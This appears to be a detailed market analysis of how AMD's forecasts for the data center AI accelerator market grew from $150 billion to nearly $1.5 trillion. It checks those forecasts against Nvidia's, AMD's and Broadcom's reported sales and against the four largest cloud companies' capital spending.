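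She said that AMD expected the data center accelerator market to come close to $1.5 trillion in 2030. This was probably July's forecast of $1.4 trillion, rounded up. A forecast of $1.44 trillion, for example, could be written as "about 1.4" on a slide and described as "close to 1.5" in a speech. Neither 张 nor 财联社 described the figure as an increase, and neither reported a new baseline, a new growth rate or a reason for a change.

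The difference is also small by the standards of these forecasts. The market would have to grow 49.6% a year to go from $200 billion to a full $1.5 trillion, compared with 47.6% to reach $1.4 trillion. July's figure is better for most purposes because AMD published it with a starting value and a growth rate.

Su said at the summit that AMD had raised its forecast for the CPU market, not the accelerator market, three times in nine months. She expected the CPU market to grow about 50% a year to over $200 billion in 2030, as she had in July. In 张's headline, the CPU forecast doubles to $200 billion, but most of that increase was almost three months old. AMD's known figures show only two increases in 2026, in May and July. Su may have been counting the original $60 billion forecast as the third.

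张 quotes Su as saying that inference already made up about 60% of the market, while 财联社's translation gives 60% as a future share. 张's version fits Su's July keynote, in which she gave 60% as the share for 2026.

AMD reported its third-quarter results in early November. In *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, Hsiao (2026) summarizes the earnings call, emphasizing demand for CPUs that run agents and support accelerators, and the first revenue from Helios. The summary includes no newer market forecast.

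The table lists AMD's forecasts for 2030. Starting values marked "implied" come from working backward at the stated growth rate.

| Date and event | Market | 2025 value | 2030 forecast | Stated yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 11, 2025, Financial Analyst Day | All data center chips of the kinds AMD sells | About $186 billion (implied) | More than $1 trillion | More than 40% |
| July 23, 2026, Advancing AI | AI accelerators | About $200 billion | About $1.4 trillion | More than 45% |
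| July 23, 2026, Advancing AI | Data center, PC, edge and embedded chips | $365 billion | About $2 trillion | About 40% |
| October 12, 2026, OCP Global Summit | AI accelerators | None reported | Nearly $1.5 trillion | None reported |
| 2025, as Su recalled it in July 2026 | Server CPUs | $24 billion to $26 billion (implied) | About $60 billion | 18% to 20% |
| May 2026, earnings call | Server CPUs | About $27 billion (implied) | More than $120 billion | More than 35% |
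| July 23, 2026, Advancing AI | Server CPUs | About $26 billion | About $220 billion | More than 50% |
| October 12, 2026, OCP Global Summit | Server CPUs | None reported | More than $200 billion | About 50% |

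## How much of the increase was a higher forecast, and how much a later year or a wider definition

AMD's first accelerator forecast was $150 billion for 2027, and its latest is about ten times that, nearly $1.5 trillion for 2030. A market that grows about 50% a year more than triples in three years, so the later date accounts for roughly a threefold increase. AMD's higher expectations account for another threefold increase, perhaps more. The wider definition of November 2025 only affects that month's $1 trillion forecast, because AMD went back to forecasting accelerators separately in July 2026.

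### The path each forecast implies

AMD gave figures only for the first and last years of each forecast. The table fills in the years between at a constant growth rate, so that forecasts with different target years can be compared. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 30 | 45 | 67 | 100 | 150 | | | |
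| December 2023 | 45 | 78 | 134 | 232 | 400 | | | |
| October 2024 | 45 | 73 | 118 | 191 | 309 | 500 | | |
| July 2026 | | | 200 | 295 | 436 | 643 | 949 | 1,400 |

AMD's figures imply annual growth rates of 49.5%, 72.7%, 61.9% and 47.6%. These differ slightly from the rates AMD stated, which were rounded or minimums. For example, $45 billion growing at 70% a year would reach $376 billion in 2027, not $400 billion. At the flat 60% that Converge Digest reported, it would reach $472 billion in 2028, not $500 billion.

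This matters most for the July 2026 forecast. Counting back from $1.4 trillion in 2030 at exactly 45% a year gives $218 billion in 2025, $317 billion in 2026, $459 billion in 2027 and $666 billion in 2028. These are 4% to 9% higher than the values in the table. The table is probably better, because it starts from AMD's estimate for 2025 and AMD said growth would be "more than" 45%.

### Which revisions were really increases

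AMD clearly raised its accelerator market forecast for the same target year only once, in December 2023. The implied value for 2025 doubled, from $67 billion to $134 billion, and the implied value for 2026 more than doubled.

Su later remembered this revision as much smaller than it was. The Next Platform reported that at the Analyst Day in November 2025, she said she thought AMD had started at $300 billion and then gone to $400 billion and $500 billion. AMD actually started at $150 billion and added $250 billion in less than six months.

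AMD's October 2024 forecast of $500 billion was for 2028, a year later than its previous forecast of $400 billion. Assuming steady growth from 2023, the new forecast implies a market of $309 billion in 2027, 23% less than AMD had previously forecast for that year. It is also lower than the previous forecast in every other year after 2023. AMD hadn't necessarily become less optimistic, since both forecasts could be right if growth slowed sharply in 2028. But the published numbers don't include a higher forecast for any year that both forecasts cover.

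In June 2025, Su said the market would exceed $500 billion in 2028. That figure is only a minimum, so it doesn't define a growth path.

AMD did raise its forecast in July 2026. The new forecast is higher than the October 2024 one by 70% for 2025, 55% for 2026, 41% for 2027 and 29% for 2028. The gap narrows because the new forecast starts higher but grows 48% a year instead of 62%. GamesBeat compared the new $1.4 trillion figure with the earlier $500 billion without mentioning that they are for different years, which makes a 29% increase for 2028 look like a 180% increase.

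The July path for 2027 is also close to the December 2023 forecast, at $436 billion against $400 billion, or 9% higher. If growth is steady, most of the change in AMD's 2027 forecast came in the six months after the first one.

The October 2026 forecast covered the same target year and products as July's. Su said the market would come close to $1.5 trillion, which is at most 7% above July's $1.4 trillion and possibly no higher. *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年” CPU市场需求将爆发式增长* (2026), a news report in Eastmoney, leaves out "close to" in its opening. From June 2023 to July 2026, the headline figure rose about ninefold.

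### Splitting the tenfold increase

The rise from $150 billion to $1.5 trillion can be split into three steps:

1. **A later year.** Extending the June 2023 forecast to 2030 at its own growth rate takes it from $150 billion to about $502 billion, an increase of 3.3 times.
2. **Higher expectations.** AMD's July 2026 forecast for 2030 was $1.4 trillion, 2.8 times that $502 billion.
3. **The October 2026 figure.** Going from $1.4 trillion to a full $1.5 trillion adds another 7%.

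Multiplying 3.3, 2.8 and 1.07 gives the tenfold increase. None of these factors represents a wider definition, because AMD described both the first and the latest figures as the market for data center AI accelerators.

Comparing the forecasts in 2027 instead of 2030 gives nearly the same multiples. The July 2026 path is 2.9 times the June 2023 forecast in 2027, and it then grows 3.2 times by 2030. But the later year adds about $350 billion in the 2030 comparison and about $960 billion in the 2027 comparison. The percentage of the dollar increase that came from the later year therefore depends mostly on whether the later year or the higher forecast is counted first.

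The increase in AMD's forecasts came almost entirely from a higher starting point. AMD's June 2023 forecast implied a 2025 market of $67 billion, but AMD now estimates that the 2025 market was about $200 billion, three times as much. The growth rate it now forecasts from 2025 on is slightly lower than the one it forecast in June 2023.

That makes the increase easier to defend if the $200 billion estimate is about right, because the increase then reflects sales suppliers have already made. But the same percentage growth is much harder to achieve in a larger market. On the June 2023 path, yearly sales rise by $15 billion in the first year and $50 billion in the last. On the July 2026 path, they rise by $95 billion in the first year and about $450 billion in the last, which is more than twice the size of the 2025 market.

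If the other old forecasts are extended to 2030, the results depend heavily on the growth rate. The October 2024 forecast would reach $1.31 trillion, slightly less than AMD's July figure, while the December 2023 forecast would reach $2.06 trillion, far more than AMD expects now. AMD never forecast either of these 2030 figures, and it had little reason to think that growth of 60% or 70% would continue for so long.

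### If growth comes early

A constant growth rate is only a yardstick, and Su herself expects faster growth in the early years. Suppose that the market grows from $200 billion by 80%, 60%, 45%, 35% and 24% in successive years. These rates are invented, but they also lead to $1.4 trillion:

| Path to $1.4 trillion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 200 | 295 | 436 | 643 | 949 | 1,400 |
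| Faster growth early | 200 | 360 | 576 | 835 | 1,128 | 1,400 |

If growth were faster in the early years, the market in 2027 would be 3.8 times AMD's June 2023 forecast for that year instead of 2.9 times. It would also be 44% above the December 2023 forecast instead of 9%, which would mean AMD had changed its view of 2027 considerably.

The 2030 comparison has a similar weakness, because it assumes that AMD would have expected 49.5% growth to continue after 2027. If AMD had expected growth to slow to 30%, its first forecast would have reached only $330 billion in 2030, and the July 2026 figure would be 4.2 times as large. Both errors would make the increase in expectations look too small, so the threefold estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, though the real increase is still probably much less than tenfold.

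### What the $1 trillion forecast contained

AMD widened its definition in November 2025, when it added CPUs and networking chips to accelerators in its $1 trillion forecast (Khaleej Times, 2025). A month later, in AMD's *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* (2025), Jean Hu specified that the networking was scale-up networking, the very fast links that join accelerators into one machine. She excluded racks, cables and data center buildings.

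Matt Ramsay added that AMD had counted only chips that it "will and could offer". That definition can widen whenever AMD adds a new kind of product, even if its view of the existing market stays the same. He also thought the growth curves would look very similar however one defined the market. That may be true when comparing AMD's forecast with the larger totals that other companies publish, but it was not true within AMD's own total, because AMD then expected server CPUs to grow only half as fast as the data center market as a whole.

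CPUs were a small part of the $1 trillion. Futurum Group put AMD's earlier outlook for server CPUs in 2030 at roughly $60 billion, which leaves about $940 billion for accelerators and networking. The Next Platform reported that AMD expected the market for CPUs in AI servers to grow from about $8.2 billion in 2025 to about $30 billion in 2030, or about half of the $60 billion.

The remainder could be somewhat larger than $940 billion, because AMD gave $1 trillion as a minimum. Slides from AMD (2025) show a data center market of about $200 billion in 2025 and growth of more than 40% a year. At exactly 40%, the market would reach $1.08 trillion in 2030, or about $1.02 trillion without CPUs. AMD gave no figure for networking, so it can't be subtracted to leave accelerators alone.

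Most of the doubling from $500 billion to $1 trillion came from the two extra years. If accelerators alone reached $500 billion in 2028 and then grew 37% a year, they would reach $940 billion in 2030. The wider definition explains only a little of the increase, about $60 billion for CPUs plus an unknown amount for networking.

The implied path also suggests that AMD had not raised its forecast for 2028. Subtracting $26 billion of CPUs from the $200 billion 2025 market leaves $174 billion for accelerators and networking. If that grew at a constant rate to between $940 billion and $1.02 trillion, it would reach about $480 billion to $500 billion in 2028. In October 2024, more than a year earlier, AMD had forecast a 2028 market of $500 billion for accelerators without networking.

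Even so, the analyst Tim Arcuri took the $1 trillion for an increase. In a December 2025 interview published by AMD, he recalled the earlier forecast of $500 billion for 2028 and told Su, "you've upped that". He also asked how AMD was winning, and Su answered that question by listing the products a supplier needs. She did not explain how much of the increase came from the later year or the longer list of chips.

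In its next forecast, in July 2026, AMD kept 2030 as the target year but counted fewer products, so the rise from $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion understates the change. The new figure is 38% to 49% higher than the $940 billion to $1.02 trillion that AMD had implied for accelerators and networking. If the new figure excludes networking, the increase for accelerators alone was even larger.

Adding AMD's new $220 billion forecast for server CPUs brings the total to $1.62 trillion, at least 50% above the November forecast for the whole data center market. In August 2026, Su said the data center market was "expanding far more rapidly than we projected just six months ago", according to the trading platform Webull.

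### Two baselines of about $200 billion

AMD used the same rounded figure for two different markets in 2025. In November 2025, about $200 billion was its estimate for all the data center chips it counted. In July 2026, slides from AMD (2026) gave about $200 billion for accelerators alone and another $26 billion for server CPUs. (Working back from $1 trillion at 40% gives only $186 billion for the November baseline, but AMD's own figure is better evidence.)

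If both figures are accurate, AMD raised its estimate of the 2025 accelerator market by at least 15%, from at most $174 billion to $200 billion. That is plausible, because when AMD gave the first estimate, about seven weeks of 2025 remained and suppliers had not yet reported their sales for the last quarter. But rounding could also explain the difference, since AMD might describe both $215 billion and $190 billion as "about $200 billion". If the first total was $215 billion, subtracting $26 billion of CPUs leaves $189 billion, which is almost the same as a second estimate of $190 billion.

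Based on the rounded figures, a higher baseline raised the 2030 forecast by about 15% between November and July, and faster expected growth raised it by another 20% to 30%. AMD's implied growth rate for accelerators rose from 40–42% a year in November to nearly 48% in July, slightly below the rate in its first forecast, in June 2023.

The footnotes don't specify what either baseline includes. The only source note on the November slide is "AMD Internal Projections". The July presentation has several pages of endnotes about benchmark tests and product specifications, but none defines the accelerator market or mentions networking or racks as part of it. AMD may or may not have counted scale-up networking with accelerators in July.

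S&P Global (2026) described the $1.4 trillion as a forecast for AI accelerators and systems. This was probably loose wording, since AMD labeled its chart "data center AI accelerator TAM", and Hu and Ramsay had said AMD's market figures exclude racks. If AMD had started counting whole racks, the increase in its accelerator forecast would be much smaller than it appears. For example, if accelerators make up two-thirds of a rack's price, a $1.4 trillion market for racks would include only about $930 billion of accelerators.

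## What the chip sellers' accounts show

Nvidia and AMD together sold about $163 billion of accelerators in 2025, more than the $150 billion that AMD's first forecast gave for the whole market in 2027. In 2026 their sales will probably nearly double to about $310 billion, which is above the 2026 level implied by every accelerator forecast AMD has published. These totals leave out Nvidia's networking equipment and all custom chips.

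### Nvidia's revenue by calendar year

Nvidia made about 96% of those 2025 sales, so the count depends mostly on how one reads its accounts. Its fiscal 2026, which ended in late January 2026, was mostly calendar 2025. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $35.6 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, then $39.1 billion, $41.1 billion, $51.2 billion and $62.3 billion for the next four. Calendar 2025 contains about one month of the first of these quarters, all of the next three and about two months of the last:

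35.6 × 1/3 + 39.1 + 41.1 + 51.2 + 62.3 × 2/3 = $184.8 billion

This assumes sales were even within each quarter. Counting days instead of months would add about $2 billion. The unconverted fiscal 2026 total is $193.7 billion, nearly 5% too high.

Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Data Center Revenue Breakdown* gives running 12-month totals for 2023, and the missing quarterly figures can be worked out by comparing these with Nvidia's later quarterly results. Data center revenue was about $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023, then $10.3 billion, $14.5 billion and $18.4 billion in the next three quarters. When AMD estimated the 2023 market at $30 billion that June, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was equivalent to about $17 billion a year, so the estimate was reasonable at the time. In the quarter when AMD raised its estimate, Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to $74 billion a year.

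The 2026 figure is partly an estimate. Nvidia's data center revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter to April, $89.0 billion in the quarter to July (NVIDIA (2026)) and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. Adding a third of the revenue from the quarter to January, to cover that month, gives about $293 billion for the year to late October.

Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the forecast is plus or minus 3% and that the quarter has an extra week. If data centers again bring in 93% of revenue, they should add about $75 billion in November and December, excluding the extra week. That would bring the total for 2026 to about $367 billion, twice that of 2025.

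Nvidia's recorded sales include some that customers have not yet paid for. The amount customers owed rose from $41 billion in April 2026 to $63 billion in July. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, explained that Nvidia had given some customers with good credit ratings more time to pay for large orders.

### Taking out the networking

Nvidia's data center revenue consists of compute, which is mainly GPUs, and networking. Compute is the closer match to AMD's definition of the market.

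Nvidia reported data center revenue from compute and networking separately until the spring of 2026. In the quarter to October 2025, compute brought in $43.0 billion and networking $8.2 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars* gave the next quarter's figures as $51.3 billion and $11.0 billion. In May, NVIDIA (2026) reported $60.4 billion and $14.8 billion for the quarter to April, and announced that it would now divide data center revenue by customer type instead.

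Kress said in August that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter. That puts it at about $17.5 billion, still a fifth of data center revenue. The 2026 estimate assumes this share holds for the rest of the year.

Networking made up only about an eighth of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. ServeTheHome connects networking's rapid growth with the NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs, which needs many fast links. Counting networking as part of the accelerator market therefore makes that market look larger and faster-growing than it is.

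Nvidia's compute revenue also includes products other than accelerators. Its rack-scale systems combine processors, memory, networking and other components (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Kress put sales of Nvidia's Grace CPU at more than $5 billion over 12 months, or about 2% of compute revenue for that period. Nvidia does not give a figure for circuit boards and other rack parts.

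One of Nvidia's planned projects gives an idea of how much a rack-scale sale can include. According to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, Kress said that each generation of equipment at a data center campus in Ohio could include 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, which covers far more than the GPU itself.

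### AMD, Broadcom and the smaller suppliers

AMD reported more than $5 billion of data center GPU revenue for 2024. The table below uses estimates for the other years.

Broadcom, the main supplier of custom chips, works with Google on its TPUs. It reported AI revenue of $3.8 billion for fiscal 2023, $12.2 billion for fiscal 2024 and about $20 billion for fiscal 2025, which ended at the start of November 2025. These figures include switch chips for AI networks, so Broadcom's accelerator sales were lower.

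This revenue includes each TPU at the price Google pays Broadcom. That price excludes what Google spends on its own chip designers and doesn't measure what the chip is worth to Google. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 of sales after production costs, so the same computing power in GPUs would probably have cost Google far more. Custom chips therefore make up a smaller share of the market in dollars than in computing power.

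Marvell, which has worked with Amazon on its Trainium chips, had about $4.2 billion in data center revenue in the fiscal year that ended in early 2025, and much of that came from optical and networking chips. Intel expected to sell only $500 million of its Gaudi accelerators in 2024 and then said it would miss that target.

The largest gap in the count is most of what Chinese companies spend on accelerators inside China. Huawei, the country's best-known accelerator supplier, does not publish its sales of these chips, and Nvidia's sales there add little to the count. Kress said that the H200 GPUs Nvidia shipped to China brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

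The table counts only Nvidia and AMD, in billions of dollars.

| Calendar year | Nvidia compute | AMD Instinct | Total without networking | Nvidia networking | Total with networking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | Under 0.5 | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| 2024 | 96 | 5 | 101 | 13 | 114 |
| 2025 | 156 | 6–7 | 163 | 29 | 191 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 295 | 15 | 310 | 72 | 382 |

The count also provides a check on AMD's estimates for past years. For 2025, the total, including all of Broadcom's AI revenue, was $183 billion without Nvidia's networking revenue and $211 billion with it. AMD's estimate of $200 billion falls between these totals, and is plausible for accelerators alone if Chinese suppliers, Marvell and others sold close to $20 billion of them.

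In December 2023, AMD estimated that year's market at $45 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue, AMD's sales and Broadcom's AI revenue come to about $39 billion. Adding Nvidia's networking revenue raises the total to $47 billion, which is closer to AMD's estimate. AMD may have based its estimate on Nvidia's published data center revenue, which includes networking. That is a reason to score its forecasts both with and without networking.

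### The forecasts against sales

The next table shows how far Nvidia's and AMD's sales were above or below the path each forecast implied. The forecasts cover the whole market, but these sales leave out custom chips and Chinese suppliers, which makes it harder for them to reach the forecast level.

| Forecast | 2025 without networking | 2025 with networking | 2026 without networking | 2026 with networking | Sales so far |
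|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023: $150 billion in 2027 | +143% | +185% | +209% | +281% | Far ahead |
| December 2023: $400 billion in 2027 | +21% | +43% | +34% | +65% | Ahead |
| October 2024: $500 billion in 2028 | +38% | +62% | +62% | +100% | Far ahead |
| July 2026: $1.4 trillion in 2030 | −19% | −4% | +5% | +30% | On course or ahead |

Even without networking, the market reached the $150 billion that AMD first forecast for 2027 about two years early. Nvidia's compute revenue alone was $156 billion in 2025, only slightly above the forecast, and a few billion of it came from CPUs. AMD adds $6 billion to $7 billion and Broadcom up to $20 billion. More than $30 billion of the combined total would have to come from products other than accelerators for 2025 to fall below $150 billion. Nvidia's 12-month compute revenue was $143.6 billion in October 2025 and $162.4 billion in January 2026,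 according to Stock Analysis, so it passed $150 billion toward the end of 2025.

AMD's December 2023 forecast of $400 billion, which many thought too high at the time, has been the most accurate of its first three. Sales including networking could come close to that figure in 2026, a year early. AMD's next forecast, in October 2024, projected a lower path, and sales have moved further away from it, so the revision made the forecast less accurate.

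AMD's November 2025 forecast of a $1 trillion market implies $280 billion for all data center chips in 2026, assuming 40% growth from $200 billion in 2025. Accelerator sales by Nvidia and AMD alone should exceed that by about 11%, before counting CPUs, networking or custom chips.

Sales in 2026 are 30% above the path of the July 2026 forecast if networking is included, and 5% above it if not. A 5% lead would be a poor result if growth comes early, as Su expects, but that figure leaves out custom chips, which should be counted. If they brought in only the $20 billion that Broadcom reported for fiscal 2025, sales without networking would be 12% above the path, and the real difference is probably larger.

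This is still an easy test, because half of 2026 was over when AMD published the forecast, and Nvidia had already reported a 92% rise in data center revenue for the quarter to April. AMD's path has the market growing 48% in 2026, while AMD and Nvidia's combined accelerator sales will probably grow about 90%.

Nvidia's outlook suggests that AMD's path may also be too low for 2027. In August, Kress expected total revenue to grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. The company raised its growth outlook in November, as 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) reported. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, so 70% growth would take it to $720 billion. If data centers still make up 93% of revenue and networking is still a fifth of that, compute revenue would be about $535 billion. On AMD's path, the entire accelerator market would be only $436 billion.

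That is Nvidia's forecast of its own sales, and some of the demand depends on its help. Kress expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from AI labs that Nvidia would support financially, for example through investments and guarantees. If those labs earn less than expected, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover some of their obligations.

### Higher prices or more chips

Blackwood notes that Nvidia did not disclose how many of its newest systems, called Vera Rubin, it had shipped or their average selling price. Nvidia's accounts do contain some evidence about prices.

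Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in August and said prices would rise further in 2027. She expected Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected it to recover slightly the following quarter as price increases took effect.

This timing suggests that Nvidia absorbed much of the higher memory cost in late 2026, and that its own price increases will show up mainly in 2027 sales. Prickett Morgan had already reported rising GPU prices in July 2026, so buyers may have been paying more for some products before 2027. But simple price increases are unlikely to explain much of a near doubling in Nvidia's revenue.

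Memory prices could matter more for the later forecasts, because Nvidia sets its prices well above its costs. Suppose an accelerator costs $25 to make and sells for $100. If higher memory prices add $5 to the cost, Nvidia has to charge about $109 to earn a margin of 72.5%, the middle of the range Kress expects for fiscal 2028. That $5 increase would add $9 to the accelerator market, although the buyer gets the same chip.

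New products also raise the average price. Kress said that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity was about $18 billion with Hopper, its 2022 GPU generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Part of that increase comes from selling more kinds of equipment, since the Vera Rubin figure includes CPUs, networking and a separate inference chip.

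These figures allow a rough estimate of volume. It assumes that all of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue came from Blackwell, and that Vera Rubin's share of data center revenue was 20% in the quarter to October 2026, as Kress expected, and half in November and December. Nvidia would then have sold equipment for about 7.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 13.8 gigawatts in 2026, an increase of 87%, while revenue rose 99%. If a fifth of the 2025 revenue came from the cheaper Hopper systems, the increase in volume would be only about 73%.

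Either way, most of the growth came from selling more equipment, measured by the power it uses. The number of GPUs probably grew more slowly, because each newer GPU uses more power, though it also does much more work. The estimate would be too high if Nvidia charged more for the same Blackwell systems in 2026 than in 2025.

Shortages held back volume at the same time. Kress called the 70% growth outlook "supply-constrained" and expected supply to limit sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, according to Peddie. They reached $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer. Commitments of that size suggest that Nvidia plans to ship a lot more, but some of the increase must also reflect higher memory prices.

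### AMD's own accelerator sales

AMD underestimated its own sales in 2024 by more than it underestimated the market. In December 2023 it expected to sell $2 billion of data center GPUs in 2024, and it sold more than $5 billion, at least two and a half times as much. Nvidia and AMD's combined sales that year were 30% above the path of AMD's market forecast. First forecasts for new products are often cautious, and AMD raised its sales forecast several times during the year.

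AMD's share of its and Nvidia's combined accelerator sales fell from about 5% to 4% in 2025. AMD's accelerator sales grew by somewhere between 20% and 40%, while Nvidia's compute revenue grew 62%. New US limits on exports to China were one cause of the fall, and AMD had estimated that they would cost it about $1.5 billion of revenue that year. With that amount added back, its share would have stayed at about 5%.

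AMD had probably still not begun to catch up with Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026. Its data center revenue rose 97% from a year earlier and 27% from the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). But Kovar reported that server CPU sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled, so the rest of the data center business, which is mostly Instinct GPUs, must have grown by less than 97%. Nvidia's compute revenue roughly doubled in its nearest quarter.

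AMD expected that to change with Helios. It forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, $3.6 billion more than in the third. Su expected data center growth to accelerate as production of Helios and the new Venice server CPU increased. The $15 billion of GPU sales that analysts projected for AMD in 2026 would be 5% of the $295 billion market implied by AMD's July forecast.

Press reports in September 2026 put AMD's target for 2027 data center revenue at about $70 billion. On its November earnings call, AMD expected total revenue to grow by over 80% in 2027 and data centers to bring in over 80% of that year's total, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). If AMD's first-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, its 2026 total would be about $52 billion, and the two percentages would imply at least $75 billion of data center revenue in 2027.

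CPUs would make up a large part of AMD's data center revenue in 2027, and AMD said its server CPU revenue could double that year. Data center revenue should be about $33 billion in 2026, assuming it was about $6 billion in the first quarter and accounts for all of the fourth-quarter increase. Subtracting $15 billion for GPUs leaves $18 billion, nearly all of it from CPUs. If that doubles to about $36 billion in 2027, a data center total of $70 billion to $75 billion would leave $34 billion to $39 billion for accelerators, more than twice the 2026 figure.

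| Year | AMD's accelerator sales | Market on AMD's July 2026 path | AMD's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6 billion to $7 billion | $200 billion | About 3% |
| 2026 (analysts' projection) | $15 billion | $295 billion | 5% |
| 2027 (implied by AMD's targets) | $34 billion to $39 billion | $436 billion | 8% to 9% |

On these figures, AMD would come close to the double-digit share that Su wants. But if Nvidia's outlook is right, the market will be much larger than AMD's forecasts imply. With $535 billion of Nvidia compute revenue, AMD would have only 6% to 7% of the two companies' accelerator sales in 2027, and its share of the whole market, which includes custom chips, would be smaller.

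## What the buyers spent, and what $1.5 trillion a year would require

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $416 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Those sums could account for most of what Nvidia and AMD sold. An accelerator market of $1.5 trillion in 2030 would require roughly $3.2 trillion to $3.8 trillion of data center investment that year.

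### Capital spending from 2023 to 2026

Capital spending is what a company pays for assets it will use for years. The table shows it in billions of dollars for the four largest buyers. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. Three of the 2023 figures are calculated from his growth rates. Amazon's 2023 figure is the total for that year in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* minus those three. Vanguard's chart doesn't name its companies, but its 2025 total matches Fitzgerald's $416 billion. The 2026 plans are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

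| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 154 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

The plans for 2026 look achievable. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To meet those plans, they need to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

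Other buyers are much smaller, but they can add tens of billions of dollars to the total. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put 2026 spending at up to $828 billion by adding as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Voronoi, a data graphics site, counted $448 billion for the four companies and Oracle together in 2025. If its figure for the four matches Fitzgerald's, Oracle spent about $32 billion.

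Published totals for 2025 vary a lot, mainly because sources count Microsoft's spending differently. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* gives $410 billion for the four companies, using Financial Times figures. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion, from Bloomberg. A table in The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* lists $65 billion for Microsoft, compared with Fitzgerald's $118 billion. About $29 billion of that gap is finance leases, under which a company in effect buys equipment in installments. The rest is probably because Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The Decoder's table compares the $65 billion with a 2026 plan of $190 billion, so Microsoft's spending appears to almost triple.

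The companies also define capital expenditure differently. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet counts only cash payments. When Epoch AI applied one definition to all four companies and Oracle, their spending grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. That is close to the annual market growth of about 70% that AMD forecast in December 2023.

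### How much of it pays for accelerators

None of the companies reports its spending on accelerators. Their totals include land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, ordinary servers and, at Amazon, warehouses, trucks and satellites. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in spending in 2025, so counting the whole amount as data center spending overstates that spending by about $38 billion. Alphabet said 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers.

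The best cost breakdown is for a single AI data center. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Bernstein estimates that GPUs make up 39% of the cost, networking about 13%, CPUs 3% and storage 1% to 1.5%. Most of the rest is mechanical and electrical equipment, such as generators, transformers and cooling.

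IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share of the largest cloud companies' spending at roughly 75%. Multiplying that by Bernstein's 39% suggests that about 29% of the four companies' capital spending pays for accelerators. Alphabet's figures give a higher estimate of about 43%, which is two-thirds of its 65%, because GPUs are about two-thirds of the computing hardware in Bernstein's example. This estimate assumes that every server Alphabet bought was an AI server.

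At those shares, the four companies would have bought between $122 billion and $180 billion of accelerators in 2025. Nvidia and AMD sold about $163 billion to all customers that year. The next table compares the two suppliers' sales, excluding networking, with the four companies' total spending.

| Year | Four buyers' capital spending | Nvidia and AMD accelerator sales | Sales as a share of spending |
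|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | $35 billion | 23% |
| 2024 | $251 billion | $101 billion | 40% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $163 billion | 39% |
| 2026 (plans and estimates) | $730 billion | $310 billion | 42% |

The ratio has hardly changed since 2024, which is good evidence that the sellers' growth reflects real building and not just chips piling up in the supply chain. The ratio isn't the accelerator share of the four companies' budgets, because other customers made some of the purchases. If the four spend 29% of their 2026 budgets on accelerators, that is about $213 billion. Other buyers would then have to account for more than $97 billion of Nvidia's and AMD's sales, because the $213 billion also has to cover Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

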